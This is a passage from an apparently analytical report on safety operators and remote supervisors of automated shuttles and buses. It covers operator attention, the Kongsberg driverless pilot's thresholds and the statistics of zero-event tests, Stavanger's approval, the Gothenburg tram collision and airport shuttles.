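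Manual skill can also fade if the automation does most of the driving. The risk was lower in Linköping and Oxfordshire, where the operators regularly drove ordinary buses on other days. It would be greater for people who only supervised. Operators of shuttles without a steering wheel need separate practice, such as Mcity's quarterly track sessions, because driving a city bus does not maintain their skill with a joystick.

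### Busy operators can still miss things

Judging by the intervention rates, many operators had too much to do to become bored. In the Hamburg pilots, the average gap between interventions ranged from two minutes to about nine, well short of the fifteen minutes after which attention dropped in research cited by Flower and colleagues. They say the automation's faults may also have helped the operators in Oxfordshire stay attentive.

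Most interventions happen at places the operator already knows, such as a junction where the shuttle needs clearance on every lap. These interventions keep the operator awake and occupied, but they give little practice in noticing a cyclist the shuttle has failed to detect. The gaze results from Linköping suggest that an operator can be alert and carry out all the routine tasks, yet still not look where an unexpected danger would come from.

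Improvements in the automation could make this worse. The operator in Oxfordshire who said that the bus could not cope once or twice per trip was describing a problem every 20 to 40 minutes, whereas operators in the first service took over every three to six minutes. The two figures count slightly different things, but the intervals were clearly getting longer within a few months.

Whether passengers and other road users are then less safe depends on which errors disappear. As an invented example, suppose a shuttle makes one dangerous error every 100 hours and its operator catches 95 per cent of these errors, so one gets through every 2,000 hours. An update makes the ride smoother by removing most of the unnecessary stops, but it removes none of the dangerous errors. The operator now has less to do, pays less attention and catches only 80 per cent, so one error gets through every 500 hours.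 The update would have to cut dangerous errors to a quarter of their previous rate to make up for the loss of attention.

If dangerous errors become rare enough, the whole system gets safer even with an inattentive operator. The difficult period comes before that, when the automation works well enough for operators to relax but cannot yet run safely without them.

No single measure solves this problem. *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* describes programmes that combine education, reporting rules, alertness monitoring, flexible schedules and extra tasks to keep operators engaged. Rotation is simpler, but in Oxfordshire it put two paid employees on a minibus, where an ordinary bus has one.

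### Attendants and remote staff in the United States

Some operators are instead overloaded. Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, observed and interviewed attendants and remote staff at a company with automated shuttles in several American cities. At one site, traffic was complex and attendants often had to intervene. Attendants there described the work as mentally and physically tiring, which is in line with the high effort ratings at HEAT.

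Some of the strain came from the vehicle. The seats had too little padding and back support, and attendants had to keep turning to see around them. They also had to raise their arms to use the display, which became more tiring over time and made their inputs less accurate. Many operators in Europe had no seat, but these complaints suggest that adding a seat is not enough if the controls and the view stay the same.

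Remote staff, by contrast, monitored several shuttles at once, often with more than ten windows open. Urgent alerts appeared silently in one tab of one program, so someone working in another window could easily miss them. This makes the vigilance problem worse, because staff must keep checking a tab where usually nothing happens.

Communication was also unreliable. The shuttle's emergency call button connected to an overseas support centre instead of the team monitoring the vehicle. Technical data from the shuttles sometimes did not reach the remote staff, so people sent each other photographs through messaging apps to work out what was wrong.

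Fox and Martelaro recommend audible alerts for urgent problems, more screen space and clear rules about who watches which shuttle. The alerts would be a cheap improvement, as long as they stay rare enough for people to take them seriously. Fox and Martelaro also want training for operators and maintenance staff to cover the technology's limits and how it performs in different conditions. They do not name the company or say how many people they interviewed, so their report shows that these problems exist but not how widespread they are.

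The weaknesses in the control room will become more serious if companies remove the attendant. At present, a person on board can stop the shuttle when remote staff miss an alert.

### Reassurance and conversation

Operators also affect how passengers experience the ride. In *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles*, Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020) studied an EasyMile shuttle on a half-mile loop at the University of Utah. Over four weeks they collected 70 questionnaires before rides and 236 after, and analysed video of 19 people who rode more than once. The operator spent more time talking with passengers than doing anything else, and tried to build their trust.

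People who had ridden more often reported better experiences and were more confident that the shuttle would get them to their destination. The correlations were weak (about 0.16 and 0.22, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and may partly arise because people who disliked their first ride were less likely to take another. Passengers who had been through an emergency stop by the shuttle reported worse experiences and were more likely to think that the operator needed to intervene, so the operator had to regain their trust.

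A second experiment on the Utah shuttle, in August 2020, tested how a visible operator affects riders. Some of the 96 riders travelled with an operator they could recognise. The rest travelled with an operator posing as a student photographer, and hardly any of them recognised the operator. Riders rated their safety at 9.7 on a ten-point scale with a visible operator and 9.5 with a disguised one, but the difference was not significant. They felt significantly more welcome and better informed with a visible operator.

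This suggests that passengers on a slow shuttle value the operator more as a host than as a guard. However, almost all the ratings were close to the maximum, so any differences would be hard to detect. The riders who did not recognise the operator still had another person in the cabin, and someone travelling alone at night might answer differently.

Passengers in Oslo emphasised safety more. For *Small talk in a small vehicle*, Aasvik, Berge and Hagenzieker (2026) interviewed 12 early users of an on-demand service in the Groruddalen district. The vehicles were NIO ES8 passenger cars, which drove at up to 60 km/h with a safety driver at the wheel. Nearly all the interviewees found the driver reassuring, and several compared the ride to a taxi. They also felt calmer when the driver explained what the car was doing, for instance that it was braking because it had detected a pedestrian.

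Passengers regarded a problem as a normal part of testing if the driver or a screen explained it, but otherwise they took the same kind of event as a sign that the technology was not good enough. An operator can explain why the vehicle braked only if the vehicle shows the reason.

Most passengers saw a takeover as a precaution, although some thought the drivers trusted the car too little. Passengers whose whole trip was driven manually were disappointed because they had come to try a self-driving car. The drivers' readiness to take over reassured passengers but also made the service look unfinished. One passenger noticed that the driver kept his hands on the wheel even when he was not steering, and thought the service would seem more realistic if the driver sat in the passenger seat, as a driving instructor does. Aasvik and colleagues interviewed a small group of volunteers, most of them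 interested in technology, so more sceptical passengers might see the driver's role differently.

Talking to passengers can also distract operators from supervising the shuttle. An operator who is explaining a stop to a passenger may be looking away from the road just as the shuttle starts again. In Oxfordshire, as at HEAT, the second crew member could talk to passengers while the first watched the traffic, but an operator working alone has to do both.

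Screens and announcements could take over some of the explaining. Carriero and colleagues conclude that displays, signs and sounds must take over the operator's role in building trust before shuttles can run without operators. Help with boarding is harder to replace. Operators in Oxfordshire had to assist passengers with accessibility needs, and those in Utah helped people get on. The Utah shuttle had an automatic wheelchair ramp, but dirt disabled it several times even though the operators cleaned it often. In Oslo, some passengers did not know how they would open the doors without a driver, and one worried about being locked in until the last stop.

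## Kongsberg Technology Park: the tests set before the operator could leave

In the autumn of 2021, a shuttle in the Norwegian town of Kongsberg carried passengers for six weeks with a remote supervisor instead of an operator on board. Sohjoa Last Mile, a project in the EU's Interreg Baltic Sea Region programme, ran the pilot and describes it in its report *The Kongsberg Pilot*. The local company Applied Autonomy organised the service with a third-generation EasyMile EZ10, and the transport company Vy provided most of the staff. The pilot in Ski had the same aim but did not achieve it. Before the operator could leave the Kongsberg shuttle, it had to complete at least 200 hours with an operator on board and meet a list of thresholds set by EasyMile.

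### The site

At that time EasyMile allowed driverless service only on sites with access control, which keeps out people such as unsupervised children. The only such site in Kongsberg was the Technology Park, an industrial area with offices and workshops. The park bans bicycles and scooters, and most employees have to leave their cars outside. The flat, 1.7-kilometre route avoided the park's hills, which were too steep for the shuttle, and areas where companies involved in national security restrict cameras. The shuttle could drive at up to 11 km/h on this route. EasyMile's *On-demand and Fully Driverless Shuttle Serves a Norwegian Technology Park* and Metropolia UAS's *Driverless robot bus pilot in Norway opened* give the route's length as 3.4 kilometres, perhaps for both directions combined.

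The shuttle still met pedestrians, lorries, cars and forklifts, but eleven signs along the route told other drivers to give way to it, so it seldom had to determine who should yield. *Automated Shuttle Services in Public Transport* (Lervåg, 2020) lists difficulty in determining this among the main weaknesses of shuttles in Norwegian pilots.

Some descriptions make the site sound more open than it was. Madland (2021), in *Unmanned vehicle operations*, describes the final step as "mixed traffic in slow speed", which is accurate only for traffic inside the park. The service in the park had no schedule and did not run in general traffic, although *Beyond Safety* (2025) repeats local reports that Kongsberg had a scheduled bus without an operator in "open traffic". In spring 2021, Kongsberg tested a shuttle on a public road with no operator on board, but staff followed it with a remote control.

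### Four phases

- Operator on board, 21 June to 3 August, at least 100 hours. The shuttle drove round the route continuously on weekdays while the operator looked for problems.
- Supervisor in training, 6 to 27 August, at least 50 hours. The operator on board remained in charge, and a newly trained supervisor practised following the shuttle from a control centre.
- Operator posing as a passenger, 30 August to 20 September, at least 50 hours. The supervisor took charge. The operator rode along without a uniform and stepped in only if the supervisor asked.
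- Remote supervision, 21 September to 4 November, no minimum. Nobody supervised from inside the shuttle, and people in the park ordered trips through a website.

The Norwegian Public Roads Administration had to permit the driverless phase too. It first wanted a report on all three phases with an operator on board. Applied Autonomy objected that the shuttle could not drive on snow without an operator, and that waiting several weeks for a decision would use up the time left before winter. The authority agreed to base its decision on data from the first two phases. It issued the permit on 13 September, a week before the end of the third phase, in which the operator was disguised. It therefore did not have the full results of the only phase that tested the remote supervisor's work. EasyMile gave its approval on 20 September, when that phase ended.

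### The field operator

The supervisor could watch the shuttle through three cameras, talk to passengers and stop the vehicle, but could not drive it. If a car blocked the route, a field operator had to walk to the shuttle and drive it round the car with a hand-held control. The road authority required that someone be able to reach the shuttle within five minutes, because it feared a stranded vehicle would disrupt traffic and create danger.

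The field operator also helped when the supervisor could not tell from the cameras whether it was safe to continue. After an emergency stop, the supervisor could let the shuttle drive on if the path was obviously clear. Otherwise, the shuttle waited until the field operator had checked the surroundings and switched the automation back on.

The five-minute rule works well on a small site. A person walking at 5 km/h covers about 400 metres in five minutes, so a field operator in the middle of a straight route can reach roughly 800 metres of it. Kongsberg's public shuttle line was about 2.5 kilometres long and would have needed three field operators on foot, or one with a vehicle.

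Removing the operator from the shuttle therefore increased the staff from one person on board to two outside, and the field operator spent most of the time idle. The two Vy employees suggested giving one person both jobs, with the control centre on a tablet. Applied Autonomy expected savings to come later, when one control centre supervised several shuttles. But each supervisor would then have to stop watching every camera all the time, which, according to Sohjoa Last Mile, will require more confidence in the vehicles, based on more data.

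### EasyMile's thresholds

Operators recorded events in a log that EasyMile provided. An internal risk committee at EasyMile compared the results with these thresholds before it allowed the pilot to move on:

| Event | Acceptable value |
|---|---|
| Localisation problems and deviations from the path | 0 |
| Operator interventions because of a risk | 0 |
| Passenger incidents, including interventions by passengers and inappropriate behaviour | 0 |
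| Inappropriate or dangerous behaviour by the shuttle at junctions | 0 |
| Manual interventions by the operator at junctions | 0 |
| Unexplained emergency stops in automated mode | 0 |
| All emergency stops in automated mode | Fewer than 0.1 per hour |
| Interactions with other vehicles | Fewer than 3 per hour |

According to Sohjoa Last Mile, the shuttle failed two of the tests. It made one unexplained emergency stop, which the committee accepted on condition that the data was analysed more thoroughly. It also had more than three interactions an hour with other vehicles, mostly cars parked in the wrong place and delivery vehicles that were allowed to stand in its path.

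Applied Autonomy persuaded the committee that these interactions annoyed passengers but were not dangerous in themselves. In return, an operator would go back on board whenever a vehicle was likely to block the route for a long time. This exception was reasonable because it dealt with the cause of the missed target and limited driverless service to times when the route was mostly clear.

The logged emergency stops are harder to reconcile with the thresholds, because Sohjoa Last Mile does not list the emergency-stop limit among the thresholds missed. The shuttle made 241 emergency stops in automated mode while an operator was on board. It covered 1,628 kilometres at an average of 6.7 km/h, which takes about 243 hours, so it made about one emergency stop an hour, ten times the limit. Even if it ran for the reported average of 6.7 hours on every scheduled weekday, about 360 hours in all, the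 rate would be nearly seven times the limit.

EasyMile was willing to disregard emergency stops caused by programming bugs, which may explain much of the difference. The committee may also have judged only the later weeks, after adjustments to the route. Either choice could be justified, but the published figures don't show whether the shuttle met the threshold.

Operators also had to decide which events to count as risks. They intervened 473 times before the driverless phase, and apparently none of these counted as a response to a risk. That is plausible if most were for parked cars, but, as with proactive overrides, nobody can check what would have happened if the operator had not intervened.

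People outside the shuttle may have noticed errors that never appeared in the log. The shuttle was programmed to stop at a pedestrian crossing if it detected anything within a set area beside the crossing. The project enlarged this area after someone complained that the shuttle had driven on when they clearly wanted to cross. Sohjoa Last Mile does not date the complaint, so it may not have come during the test phases.

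Applied Autonomy concluded that such strict requirements were perhaps unnecessary because some of them improved comfort rather than safety. This is probably true of some emergency stops, but the falls in Aalborg and Columbus show that a hard stop can injure someone. The company also had an interest in looser criteria, because failing a threshold could have ended the pilot before its main phase. It would be better to decide which stops count before anyone sees the results.

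### What zero events in 50 hours can show

Six of the eight thresholds are zero. This sounds as strict as possible, but a short test can easily produce a zero by luck.

If dangerous events happen independently at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. Solving e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *r* = 2.996/*T*, or roughly 3/*T*.

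For 50 hours, the bound is 3/50, or 0.06 events per hour, which is about one event every 17 hours. At seven hours of service a day, a shuttle that passed could still have a dangerous event every two or three days.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains how to interpret such a bound. If the true rate were higher than the bound, the chance of seeing no events would be at most 5 per cent. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent probability of being below the bound. Finding that probability requires a Bayesian calculation, which starts from an explicit assumption about how likely different rates were before the test.

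The next table gives the bound for longer tests. Its last column shows how often a shuttle averaging one dangerous event per 100 hours would complete each test without one.

| Hours without an event | 95% upper bound | Chance of passing at one event per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | One event per 17 hours | 61% |
| 100 | One event per 33 hours | 37% |
| 200 | One event per 67 hours | 14% |
| 3,000 | One event per 1,000 hours | Practically zero |

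A 50-hour test can therefore detect a shuttle that makes a dangerous error every day, but not one that makes one every few weeks. Showing that such errors occur less than once in 1,000 hours would take about 3,000 error-free hours. At seven hours per weekday, this is more than a year and a half of service, far longer than most pilots last.

The single unexplained emergency stop raises the numerator in the calculation for that threshold from 3 to about 4.7. The bound for unexplained stops is then one per 11 hours if only the last 50 hours count, and one per 42 hours if all 200 do.

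The shuttle carried only 46 passengers before the driverless phase, about one every five hours, so passenger incidents had even less opportunity to occur. If none of them had an incident, the same method gives an upper bound of 3/46, or about one incident per 15 passengers. A test of passenger safety should require a minimum number of passengers as well as a minimum number of hours.

The service could still have been safe even though the test put only a weak bound on errors. The thresholds covered warning signs, such as a deviation from the path, most of which would not injure anyone. The low speed and the closed site made serious harm unlikely even if the automation made more errors than the test revealed. These conditions probably justified removing the operator better than the number of test hours did.

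### Whether the hours can be added together

The three phases with an operator on board required at least 200 hours in total. Treating them as one test lowers the upper bound on the rate of dangerous events from one per 17 hours to one per 67, but only if the rate stayed the same throughout.

After some weeks, operators noticed places where the shuttle slowed down because objects were close to its path or the road was uneven. Applied Autonomy shifted the path there, often by only a few centimetres. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for using evidence from before a change if there is reason to believe that the change was an improvement. Moving the path away from a hedge is probably an improvement, but it could also bring the shuttle closer to something on the other side, and then the hours driven before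 the change would be misleading.

Conditions in the park changed as well. The first phase ran during the summer, with a two-week holiday break, when there were probably fewer deliveries and people about. Drivers also began to park more carefully after operators spoke to them and left flyers on their cars. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates failure rates separately for different situations, since one overall rate can hide a situation where the system often fails. In Kongsberg, hundreds of uneventful laps on an empty road would be little evidence of how the shuttle would perform with a forklift at the crossing.

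Repeated laps are also not independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) addresses this problem for software in general. If the shuttle passes the same building at the same speed a hundred times, the last fifty passes add less information than the first fifty, so the laps provide less evidence than the same number of hours of independent tests would.

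The most important difference is that an operator with a direct view of the road was responsible for stopping the shuttle during the first 150 hours, while a supervisor looking at a screen was responsible during the last 50. A frozen camera picture or a delayed stop command would not have endangered anyone in the earlier phases. All 200 hours can reasonably be pooled to estimate how often the shuttle leaves its path, but not to judge whether remote supervision works. For remote supervision, the bound remains one failure per 17 hours.

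A phased test is still sensible because it keeps the risk low at first while people gather evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* uses the term "confidence bootstrapping" for a formal version of this approach, in which a calculation determines how much operation the evidence supports at each stage. Sohjoa Last Mile gives no such calculation for the 100 and 50 hours.

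### Six weeks without an operator on board

The project aimed to run the shuttle in automated mode for 80 per cent of its operating time in the driverless phase, and it achieved 89.3 per cent. The table compares this phase with the three before it, using rates calculated from the reported totals.

| | Operator on board | Remote supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,628 km | 358 km |
| Passengers | 46 | 112 |
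| Time in automated mode | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Time in manual mode | 6.8% | 8.7% |
| Emergency stops by the automation | 241 | 59 |
| Emergency stops per 100 km | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Operator interventions | 473 | 25 |
| Distance per intervention | 3.4 km | 14.3 km |

Sohjoa Last Mile reports that emergency stops and interventions both decreased significantly over the pilot, but the distance driven was also shorter. Interventions per kilometre decreased by about three quarters, largely because of better parking and the adjusted path. Emergency stops per kilometre did not decrease, and there was still about one for every three trips. There was now no operator on board to help a passenger who fell, although Sohjoa Last Mile reports no falls.

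Interventions also fell partly because the work changed. An operator on board can take over in seconds, so it makes sense to do so even for small problems. In the driverless phase, taking over meant sending someone on foot. There were 59 emergency stops but only 25 interventions, so at least 34 stops must have ended with the supervisor resolving them remotely or the shuttle continuing by itself. If the count leaves out the supervisor's confirmations, the shuttle needed human help more often than once every 14 kilometres.

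The share of manual time rose although interventions became rarer, probably because each one took longer. If the percentages refer to driving time, manual mode lasted about two minutes per intervention with an operator on board and 11 minutes under remote supervision. The shuttle left automated mode after every emergency stop, so these times include waiting for help.

The 80 per cent goal was therefore not very demanding, since a shuttle could stand still for five minutes twice an hour and meet it. A limit on how often the shuttle needed help, or on how long passengers waited for that help, would have been closer to what a public service needs.

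The distance without an operator may also have been less than 358 kilometres. The shuttle made 163 trips, so that distance averages 2.2 kilometres per trip, more than the whole route if that was 1.7 kilometres long. The total may include the daily drive to and from a garage 2.4 kilometres away, which always had an operator on board. An operator also returned to the shuttle when a delivery vehicle blocked the path or a camera failed. Sohjoa Last Mile reports no collisions, but even 358 kilometres without a collision is compatible with an average of one every 120 kilometres.

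Cameras were the weakest part of the remote supervision. They worked poorly in bright sunlight, and the picture sometimes froze for reasons nobody could identify. The network caused no downtime, although an early workaround had delayed the video noticeably. Without an operator on board, the shuttle also lost the ability to drive past obstacles. EasyMile already offered an automatic function for this, but the project left it off because the remote supervisor could not see enough to approve the manoeuvre.

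The Vy employees thought the service was safe because they were confident that the shuttle would stop for any obstacle, even if the cameras failed. If they were right, the supervisor was there mainly to restart the shuttle and call for help, and the automation had to prevent collisions with little human backup. The 50 hours with a disguised operator did not test that backup, because the shuttle never failed to stop when it should have.

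### What passengers and other road users thought

All the passengers who answered a survey in the driverless phase felt safe or very safe, and all rated the experience as good or very good. Most would have used the shuttle even without a remote supervisor, and most were content to contact one by telephone. They wanted to know whether the shuttle was in automated or manual mode, and wanted it to go faster.

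These answers come from people who chose to ride, and Sohjoa Last Mile acknowledges that they may already have liked the idea. Some may also have come for the gift cards that the project hid on board. A second survey covered people in the park who had encountered the shuttle but not ridden it. A third felt less safe in traffic because of it, and several wanted clearer signals, especially at crossings. Most would still rather have artificial intelligence than a human operator control the bus.

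People waiting at a crossing could not tell which area the shuttle monitored. It stopped for two colleagues standing beside the crossing with their backs to the road, and it could drive past someone just outside the area. An on-board operator could have waved these people across. Remote supervision did not replace this, and the Vy employees also asked for better communication with people outside the shuttle.

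Few people needed the service. The route was short and flat, and users felt that the shuttle had little advantage over walking. A route through the hills would have attracted more passengers, but it was outside the conditions in which EasyMile allowed the shuttle to drive.

### The public bus line in the same town

Brakar, the regional public transport company, ran another EasyMile shuttle on public roads in Kongsberg from April 2019 to December 2021. *Selvkjørende buss Kongsberg* (Jordbakke, 2022) summarises the experience from project documents and three group interviews. The service, Line 450, connected the railway station with the Technology Park and replaced an ordinary bus on part of its route. The shuttles covered 12,175 kilometres. There was almost always a host on board, who drove round obstacles.

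From September 2020, Line 450 used a third-generation EZ10, the same model as the driverless service, so comparing the two shows how much the site mattered. On the public road, the shuttle stopped in fog and could not run in snow. When turning on some hills, it detected the ground as an obstacle. Exhaust from idling cars disturbed its sensors. As in other pilots, drivers overtook the shuttle dangerously, and it braked hard when they cut in, even if they were already pulling away.

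The new model made emergency stops about as often as the old one, and the average speed did not improve during the project. Vy's driver saw very little progress in three years and doubted the shuttle could ever drive Line 450 by itself. Others in the project thought it ran more smoothly than at the start, when its sensors had been far too sensitive.

For 15 days in May and June 2021, the shuttle ran on part of Line 450 without a host on board. Hosts followed it and could stop or steer it with a remote control. It completed about 90 round trips without any traffic problems, and the hosts never had to take over. But such a small number of trips does not rule out a takeover rate as high as one in 30, or one every five days at six trips a day. Hosts also noticed that pedestrians were unsure whether the shuttle would stop and waited until it had passed.

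Sohjoa Last Mile calls the Technology Park pilot the first of its kind in Norway, which is accurate if it means the first service whose supervisor could not see the shuttle directly. Besides the test on Line 450, a shuttle had already carried employees without an attendant at the Herøya industrial park, in a trial that Highways News' *EasyMile introduces Level 4 autonomy to Norway* describes as initially lasting five days.

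Line 450 cost 12.5 million Norwegian kroner to operate, or about 1,000 kroner per kilometre. Participants estimated that a self-driving bus with a host cost six to eight times as much to run as a conventional bus. They regarded removing the host as essential for lowering costs. However, if a driver accounts for half the cost of running a conventional bus and a host costs as much as a driver, a shuttle without a host would still be 5.5 to 7.5 times as expensive as a conventional bus.

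Interviewees also thought that shuttles that followed a virtual rail offered passengers too little, and wanted Norway to try vehicles that could already drive in mixed traffic without a driver. Vy has since received approval to run a different make of bus in Stavanger without a safety driver, according to EVMagz.

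## Buses in 2026: where the operator has left and where one remains

The bus that Vy runs in Stavanger is much larger and faster than the shuttles in Kongsberg. It is a Turkish-built Karsan e-ATAK, which is 8.3 metres long, carries up to 52 passengers and typically drives at about 40 km/h. Adastec supplies its driving software. Vy operates the bus for Kolumbus, the regional public transport authority. Applied Autonomy, which organised the driverless service in Kongsberg, supplies xFlow, the system that connects the bus to a control centre.

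### What Norway approved in Stavanger

Urban Transport Magazine's *Stavanger as a European real-world testbed* traces the project back to 2017, when Kolumbus tested small shuttles in a business district. The e-ATAK bus began carrying passengers in June 2022 with a safety driver on board. In 2023 the service expanded to junctions with traffic lights and a tunnel about 800 metres long. In spring 2026, the Norwegian Public Roads Administration allowed Vy and Kolumbus to run the bus without a safety driver.

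The approval covers only selected sections of the line, according to Urban Transport Magazine, so it is narrower than many headlines suggested. Futurism, citing the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, reports that the bus also had to pass a conditional pilot before the public service could start.

According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norge får første selvkjørende buss i Europa* (2026), someone still stays on board to help passengers and deal with unforeseen problems, but does not drive. The bus also needs permission from the control centre before it changes lanes or overtakes. Staff there watch live camera pictures over 5G and help when the bus signals that it needs it. It is unclear which of these arrangements the permit requires and which the operators chose.

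People still intervene in the e-ATAK's driving, but from a control room, where they give it clearance to overtake. The bus then steers itself, which is an advance on the older shuttles, whose operators had to steer round a parked van with a joystick. But it still has to wait for clearance, and the person giving it sees the road only on a screen.

There is little public evidence for the approval. Pplware's *Autocarro autónomo transporta pessoas pela primeira vez sem condutor na Noruega* quotes Gry Johansen, a director at the roads administration, who had no concerns about letting the driver leave the seat. She said the bus had behaved at least as well as a good driver in tests covering speed, obstacles in the lane and pedestrians at crossings. The risk assessments were also positive.

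The authority presumably saw much more than this, since Urban Transport Magazine reports that every Norwegian permit requires a safety case, a risk assessment and procedures written for the specific route and vehicle. But Johansen gave no figures for takeovers, hard stops or kilometres. Kongsberg had published a list of thresholds for its driverless pilot, so readers could see where the shuttle had missed them. The most useful figure for Stavanger would be how often the safety driver took over on the approved sections during the last few months. A test at a pedestrian crossing shows that the bus stops for people, but it doesn't measure how often the bus stops unnecessarily.

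### Whether the driverless service has begun

Reports conflict on whether a bus in Stavanger has begun running without a safety driver. Drones' *Autonomous public transportation* reports that a driverless bus has carried passengers there since April 2026. Pplware says a pilot began in April on a route from Gausel past the university hospital to the university, and would open to anyone from May if it went to plan. On 22 July, however, Teknisk Ukeblad still expected driving without a safety driver to begin "later this month", on a route considerably longer than the existing one.

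These accounts are compatible if the April journeys were trial runs with passengers and the regular service was delayed. Karsan's target was the third quarter of 2026, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Norwegia wprowadza autonomiczny autobus bez kierowcy do ruchu miejskiego*. The safest conclusion is that the bus has carried people without a safety driver, but that regular driverless service had been announced and not yet started in late July.

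Small buses on line 301 in Tampere, Finland, have run without safety drivers since 24 June 2026, Kaleva's *Robottibussit huristelevat nyt Tampereella ilman turvakuljettajia* (2026) reports. They carry up to 12 passengers at no more than 25 km/h, and remote staff monitor them. Teknisk Ukeblad's headline calls the Stavanger bus the first self-driving one in Europe with no driver at all. Whether that is right depends on what counts as a bus and as a service. If Stavanger's regular service had not started by late July, Tampere's started earlier.

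The Tampere buses have nobody on board to carry out the operator's other duties, such as helping passengers. Passengers have to wear seat belts. There is room for prams, but no ramp or wheelchair space.

### A collision with the same bus in Gothenburg

On 25 May 2026, a tram ran into the back of another e-ATAK in Gothenburg, Sweden, about an hour into the bus's first day with passengers. Vy also operated this bus, which used the same Adastec software and had a safety driver on board.

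The Machine Record's *A tram ran into the back of Vy's autonomous bus in Gothenburg* summarises Vy's internal investigation of the crash. The bus was driving itself down a street when an amphibious tour bus approached from the other direction. The safety driver pressed the brake lightly. As the tour bus passed close to the centre line, the automation braked hard, stopping the bus from 27 km/h in 2.84 seconds. A tram travelling about 12 metres behind at 28 km/h hit the bus at about 22 km/h. Nobody was seriously hurt, although some passengers went to an emergency department to be checked.

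Vy concluded that the tram had probably followed too closely but that the bus's hard braking may have disrupted traffic. The figures support both points. The bus slowed at an average of 2.6 metres per second squared, close to the rate that can topple a standing passenger, and stopped in about 11 metres, so the tram had about 23 metres in which to stop. If the tram driver took one second to react, the tram would have had to brake at about 2 metres per second squared over the remaining distance. Trams normally brake more gently than that, although their emergency brakes can reach that rate. Either a longer gap or gentler braking by the bus could have prevented the collision.

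Karsan, however, said that the incident did not appear to be related to the driving system, according to Sustainable Bus' *Karsan autonomous bus involved in Gothenburg tram collision*. Magyarbusz.info's *Swedish Transport Authority Halts Gothenburg Autonomous Bus Project* (2026) reports that Karsan's preliminary investigation found that the bus had followed its safety protocols and that the tram had not kept its distance.

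The Swedish Transport Agency nevertheless revoked the permit in early July. Omni's *Självkörande buss i Göteborg får tillståndet indraget efter krock* reports that, according to one of the agency's investigators, the collision contributed to the decision but was not the only reason. According to magyarbusz.info, the agency had already found weaknesses during the approval process in how the bus behaved in certain traffic situations and in how well the safety driver could intervene. Vy had made changes, but the agency concluded from the collision that the risks remained.

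Even if Karsan, as the manufacturer, could show that its software did what its designers intended and that the driver behind was at fault, the agency still had to decide whether the same thing was likely to happen again. A bus that brakes hard for an oncoming vehicle in a narrow street will meet many more of them. Teknisk Ukeblad's remark that investigations had cleared the automated system deals only with fault.

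The most important finding is that the safety driver did not take control, which was the main safeguard in Vy's risk assessment for this type of traffic situation. The driver noticed the tour bus but only touched the brake, so the automation stayed in control. Taking over fully would probably have avoided the hard stop, since the driver had evidently judged that slowing slightly was enough. But the driver had only a moment to decide, and had to predict that the automation would respond to the situation differently.

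In Stavanger, there would be no driver to provide this safeguard, and a person in a control room could hardly react in time. Vy therefore has to prevent such situations through the software or the choice of route. It helps that Stavanger has no trams, and Norway's transport minister, Jon Ivar Nygård, told NRK that the city's bus-only roads make automated buses easier to use. But a lorry can also follow a bus too closely, so the number of unnecessary hard stops matters even on an easier route.

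Västtrafik, the public transport authority in Gothenburg, ended this part of the trial in September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Göteborg gir opp selvkjørende buss* quotes project manager Per Nyrenius, who said that city-centre traffic was too complex for the current technology. The project had already moved from its first planned route because traffic there was too difficult.

### Airports and the 99.9 per cent

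Airports control who may enter the area where aircraft park, so the operator is easier to remove there, as was the case in Kongsberg's Technology Park. At Tallinn Airport, the Estonian company Auve Tech was authorised in August 2026 to run its MiCa shuttles without safety operators on board. The eight-seat vehicles carry maintenance staff, tools and equipment between the hangars of the company Magnetic MRO. AviationPros reports that the shuttles cover about 1,000 kilometres a week with an average "autonomy rate" of 99.9 per cent. Each shuttle currently has its own remote supervisor.

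Auve Tech supplied the percentage, and the report does not define it. The definition makes a large difference:

- If it is a share of distance, people drive about one kilometre a week. That could be a single tow-like move to a hangar or fifty short manoeuvres of 20 metres.
- If it is a share of time, and the shuttles average 15 km/h, they run for about 67 hours a week and people drive for about four minutes of it.
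- If it is the share of trips without manual driving, and a trip is one kilometre long, one trip a week needs a driver.

None of these versions of the rate would count clearances by the remote supervisor. The rate may also come mostly from the period when an operator was still on board. The staffing is more informative. The company still assigns one person to each vehicle, so it does not yet rely on the shuttles to run unwatched. Auve Tech is developing systems that would let one supervisor oversee several shuttles.

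Zurich Airport also removed the safety drivers from its shuttles in September 2026. According to Watson's *Am Flughafen Zürich fahren neu Shuttlebusse ohne Sicherheitsperson*, two shuttles had covered more than 15,000 kilometres there with a safety driver since March 2025. They were to run without passengers for the first four weeks after the change, and then airport employees could ride again. The route does not cross any taxiways. The former safety drivers trained as remote supervisors and are eventually meant to watch several vehicles at once. They already know from their time on board where the shuttles tend to hesitate.

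### Where an operator still rides along

WSB-TV's *New driverless shuttles hitting the Atlanta streets* (2026) reports that the shuttles run without drivers, but they are "driverless" only in a loose sense, because an attendant is always on board to take manual control if necessary. The attendants stay in contact with a command centre. Beep, which also ran the Charlotte pilot, operates the service. The shuttles run every 12 to 15 minutes on a route of about a mile, with four stops between a metro station and an entertainment district.

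Grab and ComfortDelGro run shuttles in Punggol, a district of Singapore, where on-board operators also help to develop the software. The Straits Times' *No hands on steering wheel, but fully alert* follows Sherman Seng, one of 13 safety operators in a ComfortDelGro team. He drives the shuttle manually to the pick-up point each morning. Once the automation is in control, he keeps his hands off the wheel and records its mistakes, including abrupt braking, sharp turns, failure to turn on hazard lights at stops and "indecisive" behaviour when it should give way to oncoming traffic.

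The operators pass these observations to the engineers and try out new software on a test vehicle before it is used with passengers. Operators in Hamburg and Merrifield lacked this kind of link with the developers. The notes also include mistakes that a takeover count would miss, such as when the bus hesitates at a narrow spot and then drives on. Like the Detroit operators' accounts, the notes are better for finding problems than for measuring how common those problems are.

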